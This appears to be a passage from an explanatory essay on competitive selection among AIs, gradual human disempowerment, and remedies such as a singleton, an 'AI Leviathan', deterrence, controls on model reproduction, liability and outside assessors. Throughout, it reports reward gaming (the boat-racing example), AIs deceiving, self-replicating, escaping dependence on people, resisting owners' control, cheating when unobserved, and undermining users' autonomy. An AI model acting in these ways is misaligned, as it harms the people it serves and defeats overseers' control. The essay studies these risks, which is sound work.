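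David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that investors would eventually stop paying to educate people because machines would offer better returns. He thinks there is a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Like Hendrycks's similar figure, this estimate can't be calculated from the argument.

This is selection among companies and states, as in Critch's story of the production web. Better motives in each AI would not prevent it. Even if the AIs did exactly what their operators asked, Hendrycks could still call them selfish in his broad sense.

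### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he praises the point that human culture has had to keep people productive and alive, but argues that if AIs do what their owners want, the owners stay in control. Power might then become concentrated in very few hands, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. He thinks the owners would lose power too only if the AIs were misaligned.

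Defenders of the paper reply that a government's AIs would probably serve the institution, not its leader, just as Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how they are spent. A critic answered that the way English kings lost their powers looks more like a seizure than a gradual loss, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later forced out James II. To a citizen with no wages and no influence, it may matter little whether a few owners are in charge or nobody is. But the difference affects how likely the outcome is, because powerful people who could see themselves losing control would try to stop it.

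There is little evidence on any of this. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that since 1954 research has repeatedly found statistical predictions to be more accurate than human judgement in some fields. He wants people to hand over more such decisions, but fears that competition could continue the process until nobody is in charge. His list includes a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. It found patterns in which the AI undermined users' autonomy, and the potential for this appeared to be growing. That study concerns individuals who rely on AIs. To learn whether institutions are ceasing to need people, researchers would have to examine, for example, the share of taxes that comes from wages, or whether spending on education falls where AI has taken over most of the work.

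### Carvalho's political economy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is more concerned with the people who control AIs. He presents his account as an unlikely worst case, in which short-sighted adaptations, rather than a conspiracy, form "an evolutionary path to a dystopian future".

Governments in rich countries need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care, and they fear falling behind their rivals in AI. They therefore exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. Next they finance the leading companies, protect them from spies and restrict competition among them. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership "the AI complex". Its companies can borrow cheaply because the state backs them, so they buy up suppliers and customers. Other firms dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, and then can't easily go back. This lets the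 AI companies raise their prices and take most of those firms' profits.

As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more people need welfare. The government has to turn to the AI companies for money, which gives them a say in what the government funds. In the past, the rich needed other people as workers and soldiers. Carvalho thinks that governments built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and that once machines can do the work and the fighting, the rich would have no reason to keep paying for public schools or a basic income.

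In this story, the economy becomes concentrated only if the best AI stays expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho thought this had become less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download. But even if Hanson's forecast of many competing AIs came true, mutual dependence could end, and people could lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. In Carvalho's worst case, competition between states also leads governments to suppress competition between companies.

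### How economists reply

Other economists give several reasons to expect a better outcome. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new machines benefit workers only under the right conditions, such as strong unions or technology that assists people instead of replacing them. But in 2023 they thought AI was too limited to cause mass joblessness and would mainly lower many people's wages. This reassurance depends on AI remaining limited, so it weakens as AI improves.

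Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which AI speeds up growth by automating work. If AI also automates the production of new ideas, income per person in the model can become infinite within a finite time. Nobody expects literally infinite income, but if growth were anything like that fast, even a small share of the income would make people very rich. Carvalho objects that without the right policies this growth might not happen, and that output could even shrink if machines replaced people. Income per person is also an average, so it doesn't show who receives the income.

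Economists could also appeal to comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein do. Carvalho answers that this argument treats human ability as fixed. If AIs did most skilled work, young people would have less reason to learn it and fewer experts to learn from, so human abilities would decline while AIs improved.

People could also live on investments or on taxes paid by automated companies. If they had AIs to invest for them, they could do it as well as anyone else. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why economists who make such forecasts assume that AIs will own little property and that anyone will respect human property rights indefinitely. Today's owners also depend on the courts, which mostly protect them. But a worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, while someone who lives entirely on investments can't. Ownership can therefore replace wages only if the courts and the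 state continue to protect people's interests, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### If everyone agreed on the facts

Suppose people have so few children that the human population falls to zero over three centuries. They live comfortably throughout, and nobody robs them. AIs that joke, quarrel and make friends gradually take over the work and then the planet. Hanson's argument implies that these AIs are our heirs, like children who inherit the family house. Many other people would call this extinction, and learning more about the AIs would not change their minds.

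If the AIs were not conscious, many of those who had accepted the first story would find it horrifying. Hanson himself would not welcome a version in which people starved within thirty years of losing their jobs, which is why he proposed insurance against it. The disagreement over values is therefore mainly about whether the heirs need to be human if they are conscious and nobody suffers in the handover. Much of the difference between people who are alarmed and people who are calm comes from their predictions about consciousness, property and law.

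Assadi describes an evolutionary future that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand, but says it is "not defined in normative terms". He thinks value erosion is plausibly an existential risk, though he leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

His definition uses the wishes of those who came before. Hanson prefers to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their own values. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would have been glad once they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong.

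Hanson doesn't think reasoning did much to change values, so he can't assume Aristotle would be persuaded. Carlsmith points out that this undermines Hanson's advice. If our descendants' values would appal us even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it more, not less. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about one generation controlling all the later ones.

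Hanson proposes letting digital minds change their values about as much as people would have changed theirs without AI, even if much faster. This is a reasonable way to judge the distant future, because it compares AIs with the descendants we would otherwise have had, whose values would also have differed from ours. But the speed matters to people who are alive during the change. Many of the people whom AIs displace would live to see it happen, whereas Aristotle, who defended slavery, had been dead for more than two thousand years when most of the world abolished it.

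## Remedies: ending competition or changing what it rewards

People who don't want competition to choose their successors can try to end it or change what it rewards. Either way, they have to interfere with something natural selection needs, by limiting which new kinds of AI appear (variation), controlling what passes from one version to the next (retention), or changing which kinds spread (fitness).

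### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

Assadi thinks people can choose their future only if at least one of three conditions holds. A world government could ban practices that competition would otherwise force on everyone. Strong coordination between states could do the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and survive.

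He uses these conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts the three figures at 70%, 60% and 50% must think an evolutionary future is at least 21% likely, assuming that people don't first die out or lose control to an AI. That person would have to be almost 98% sure of a strong defensive advantage to bring the minimum below 1% without changing the first two figures. The formula depends on the assumption that unrestrained competition leads to a future almost nobody would have chosen. Cowen would question that assumption, at least for the period in which people pick the AIs that please them.

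A world government would use force to change what competition rewards, since a practice punished everywhere stops being an advantage. States might create one by consent, or one state might conquer the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

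Coordination also changes fitness, but the competitors have to punish each other for breaking the rules. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They enforced the system themselves, which was fairly easy because a fisher in the wrong place was in somebody else's way. AI laboratories would find it harder to enforce an agreement, because a laboratory that secretly trains a forbidden AI is much harder to notice.

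States also need a reason to keep their promises. Assadi describes a proposal for climate treaties in which each country deposits money in advance and loses it by breaking the agreement. The deposits for an AI treaty might have to be enormous. If a country would gain $50 billion by cheating and inspectors would catch it half the time, its deposit would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it.

Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write software that would cheat in an imaginary nuclear inspection but look honest to experts. The winning program could identify an object containing very little fissile material as a real weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

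A strong defensive advantage would leave competition in place but stop the winners from driving out everyone else. It is attractive because it requires no agreement with rivals. But governments can't simply decide to have it, since it depends on what future weapons and defences are like, and perhaps on the physics of space.

Assadi is cautious about acting on any of this. If competition overrides what leaders want, they may be unable to stop it. He thinks coordination may be a more promising aim than world government, which could become a global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who pointed out that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

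### The singleton as a remedy

Bostrom nevertheless argued in 2004 that a singleton might be the only remedy. To protect conscious beings who have time for play and friendship from more efficient competitors, he considered preventing the competitors from arising or changing the conditions so that they no longer won.

Preventing new variants is technically possible in simple cases. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can copy itself with variations that its copies inherit, but can also set its mutation rate to zero. Its lineage then copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. However, Bostrom expected dangerous variants to come from learning and new combinations of abilities as well as copying errors. Preventing all of these might require a society that never changed. Prevention would also come too late if the original population already included a few individuals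 who wanted to multiply at any cost. AI companies face a simpler obstacle, since a company that froze its models would lose its customers to one that kept improving them.

Bostrom therefore preferred to use taxes and subsidies to change what competition rewards. In his scenario, digital minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. Suppose a conscious worker charges $100 for each of two tasks. A module that does the first for $60 would win the work, but a $50 tax raises its price to $110, so the worker keeps the job. A module that does the second for $10 still wins at $60 after the tax. The tax thus preserves the largest savings, which a ban would lose. Modules that posed no threat to conscious beings could go untaxed.

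But a country with such a tax would grow more slowly than one without it. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 5%, the second will be 2.6 times as large as the first after fifty years and almost seven times as large after a hundred. Selection would then act on countries instead of minds. Governments that foresaw this might drop the tax long before they fell behind. Bostrom concluded that only a power with no outside competitors could keep the tax.

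Bostrom's remedy is thus the concentration of power that Hanson thought unlikely. A stable alliance would be enough, or a moral code that everyone had reason to follow and enforce, so it need not be a dictatorship or even a government. The arrangement could allow great variety, but whatever its form, nobody could be free to leave it.

Bostrom acknowledged that people in a badly run singleton would have no better neighbours to move to or copy, and that surveillance and mind control might make the singleton permanent. Even a well-meaning singleton could do great harm if it taxed the wrong things, because it would have no rival whose success revealed the mistake. Hanson has also warned that world government might decay from lack of competition. An attempt to create a singleton by force could start the kind of war the singleton was meant to prevent.

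### From better goals to an AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposed several more limited measures in 2023 and explained how each could fail. The most direct is to give AIs better objectives, which changes what training rewards. His usual example of a bad objective comes from a boat-racing game in which an AI earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored highly without finishing the race.

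Even an objective that works as intended may serve one value at the expense of others. He suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Utilitarians might hold 40% of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists 30% each. If the utilitarians wanted to replace people with happier beings and the Kantians refused, they might agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible. Any willing developer could adopt such a parliament, but its weakness is that a less careful developer can sell an AI without one.

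Hendrycks would also put safeguards inside the AI. An artificial conscience would check each planned action and block immoral ones, and other tools would search the AI's workings for signs of deception. These measures affect fitness by letting developers reject AIs with faults that ordinary tests miss. But an AI could pass an honesty check while sincerely believing that a dangerous plan was safe. Hendrycks compares this to human self-deception, citing a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. Also, if developers repeatedly inspect models and keep only those that pass, they select for any faults that the inspection can't detect.

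None of this would be enough even if every AI had good goals, because of what Hendrycks calls "goal subordination". In 2010 two US federal agencies were working against each other while doing their jobs. The Department of Agriculture was paying for advertisements that urged Americans to eat more cheese, while another agency was telling them to eat less saturated fat. AIs that faithfully served different owners could likewise defeat each other's purposes, or together produce a result that none of the owners wanted.

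Hendrycks therefore proposed an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's idea that people give up some power in return for protection. Many AIs, with help from people, would join forces against any AI that tried to exploit or dominate the rest. Hendrycks takes the model from Boehm, who argued that early human groups kept the peace by uniting against bullies. Like Brin's rival AI police, the Leviathan would lower the fitness of AIs that break the rules, but it depends on AIs cooperating, whereas Brin wants them to gain by exposing each other.

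The Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others together, and it may fail well before that. A coalition would need about 43% of the remaining resources to match an AI that held 30% of the total. The AIs might also turn on people once they had learned to act together. Hendrycks would guard against this by making AIs depend on people to function or spread, but he admits that selection would favour AIs that escaped this dependence. A Leviathan strong enough to restrain every AI would also meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

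For similar reasons, Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, but to write the rules before accidents happen. He would also withhold rights from AIs for several decades, since rights would limit people's power over which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein would grant some rights early to give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Hendrycks's most ambitious request is for companies and countries to cooperate so closely that they "extinguish competitive pressures".

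### Deterring a bid for dominance

Two years later, Hendrycks was much less hopeful about such cooperation. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the AI data company Scale AI. The paper rejects a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. It also rejects leaving AI unregulated, and it rejects a US "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it.

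Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals suffer whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state should dare to try. They think this describes the present situation between the leading powers, much as mutual assured destruction described the Cold War. They also propose tracking AI chips and protecting models from theft, so that terrorists can't get either.

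This plan, which its supporters call the "Multipolar Strategy", stabilises competition more than it reduces it. It makes an all-out bid for dominance too dangerous to be worthwhile, and it would keep several powers in existence. Tracking chips and guarding models also limits who can copy the most capable AIs, which restricts retention. But the plan encourages states to compete in other ways, such as adopting AI weapons and automating their economies.

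Hendrycks and colleagues still expect competition to push companies to hand decisions to AIs, and threatening to bomb a data centre doesn't address that pressure. For the everyday economy, they propose legal rules for AI agents in the spirit of existing law. This proposal is closer to Hanson's position than the rest of their strategy is.

Deterrence can work even if rivals don't trust each other, but they have to know what the others are building and agree roughly on what would justify an attack. This is easier with a sudden dash for superintelligence than with the gradual progress that both Hanson and Hendrycks expected, because no single month of gradual progress seems to justify a war. A government might also mistake an ordinary project for a threat and attack it. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings in stages, more openness about data centres and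 building them far from cities.

They fear that without restraint, frightened governments might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their AI rather than let a rival win. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance of igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million. They also think AI often favours attackers, because a new disease spreads faster than a cure and many power and water systems run on outdated software. If so, Assadi's defensive advantage will not arrive soon.

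### Controlling how AIs reproduce

Biologists tend to look for a remedy in controlling reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to The Brighter Side, to limit which AIs leave copies, a person would have to approve any step by which an AI deployed itself or moved to its own computer. Developers would record and review the origins of merged models and of adapters, which are small files that change a model's behaviour, to control which variants are kept. Routine tests would put deceptive models at a disadvantage.

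Rana and Singh add that every variant of an agent should carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. If a fault appeared in one version, cloud companies could then refuse to run its descendants. They also want independent records of an agent's riskiest actions and tests of whether it still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions.

These controls are more specific than a call to end competition, and companies could keep competing under them. But they work only if almost everyone who can run a capable model cooperates. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a signature does nothing on a computer whose owner ignores it. Small gaps matter because copies multiply. If inspectors controlled 99.9% of a million self-copying AIs and the other thousand doubled every week, there would be more than a million uncontrolled copies after ten weeks.

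This is why the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". No single country could provide that, only a world authority or an agreement with hardly any exceptions. Controlling software files would therefore require something close to Bostrom's singleton, at least for this one purpose.

Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration in support, but its precautionary principle calls for "cost-effective measures". Requiring approval for self-copying agents would probably be cost-effective, since few businesses need agents that multiply without permission. It is much less clear that absolute control over every altered copy of every model would be cost-effective.

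### Making owners pay

Economists usually prefer to make harmful AIs more expensive to own rather than restrict their reproduction. The taxi firm whose scheduler secretly breaks traffic law has no reason to replace it while other people bear the harm. If the firm has to compensate the victims, it does have a reason. Liability thus reduces the scheduler's fitness, and it needs only courts and a legislature, not a treaty. But it removes the scheduler's advantage completely only if courts catch offenders often enough and make them pay enough.

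Liability works badly when a disaster does more damage than the company that causes it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its average loss is $10 million a year. It bears 1% of the risk, so it will spend too little on avoiding it.

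Compulsory insurance can correct some of this, because the owner pays for risk before anything goes wrong. If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, a fair premium is $10 million a year. For an AI ten times as safe, it is $1 million, so the owner saves $9 million a year by using the safer one. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are none for an AI takeover, which no insurer could pay for anyway. US law deals with a smaller version of this problem by making nuclear operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, while capping what the industry owes.

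Hanson has a more unusual answer, which he calls "foom liability". In a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he proposed that when an AI causes harm, its owner should pay

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, and *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include the AI deceiving people, improving itself, stealing or resisting its owner's control. Legislators would choose *M* and *F*. Suppose they set *M* at $90,000 and *F* at 5, and an AI does $10,000 of damage. The owner owes $100,000 if no warning signs contributed and $62.5 million if four did. A small theft that resembled the start of a takeover could therefore cost the owner more than a large ordinary accident. This would give owners a reason to prevent disasters for which nobody could sue them.

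The proposal would work best if change is gradual and small failures come before large ones. It would do little about an AI that behaved perfectly until it could win. High penalties also give owners a stronger reason to hide near misses, so selection might favour companies that are good at hiding them. It would help to lower charges for owners who promptly report their own failures and to reward employees who expose unreported ones.

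Contracts and disclosure help customers choose well. A buyer can insist on a warranty or the right to take its data elsewhere, which makes a bad AI easier to drop. Published test results can change which products sell. But contracts protect only the people who sign them, and disclosure achieves little if buyers don't mind the harm or developers train their models to pass the published test.

Antitrust law, which prevents companies from monopolising a market or forming cartels, preserves variation by keeping alternatives available, and so protects the economists' first premise. It can also interfere with other remedies. If all the leading AI companies agreed to delay a dangerous product, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. A government could make an exception for safety, but companies might then use it to keep prices high or newcomers out. Stronger competition would also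 reduce profits, and Shleifer's theory predicts that less profitable companies will behave less ethically.

### Outside assessors

Insurers, courts and customers can reward good conduct only if they can see it, and AI companies control most of the evidence. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors.

Assessors who can see how a company tests and uses its models might find faults that customers would never notice, such as cheating only when an agent expects no one to check. If buyers then avoided the model, or an insurer charged more to cover it, the fault would lower the model's fitness instead of raising it, without anyone having to stop competing.

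However, assessors invited by a company have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for authorities that can punish a bank, and the bank can't send them away. Invited assessors can only report what they find, and they depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to offend it. A competitor that admits no assessors also keeps its faults private, so a company that publishes an honest report may look worse than one with more to hide. That would change if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies that had no outside assessors, because secrecy would then lose a company more business than a bad report would.
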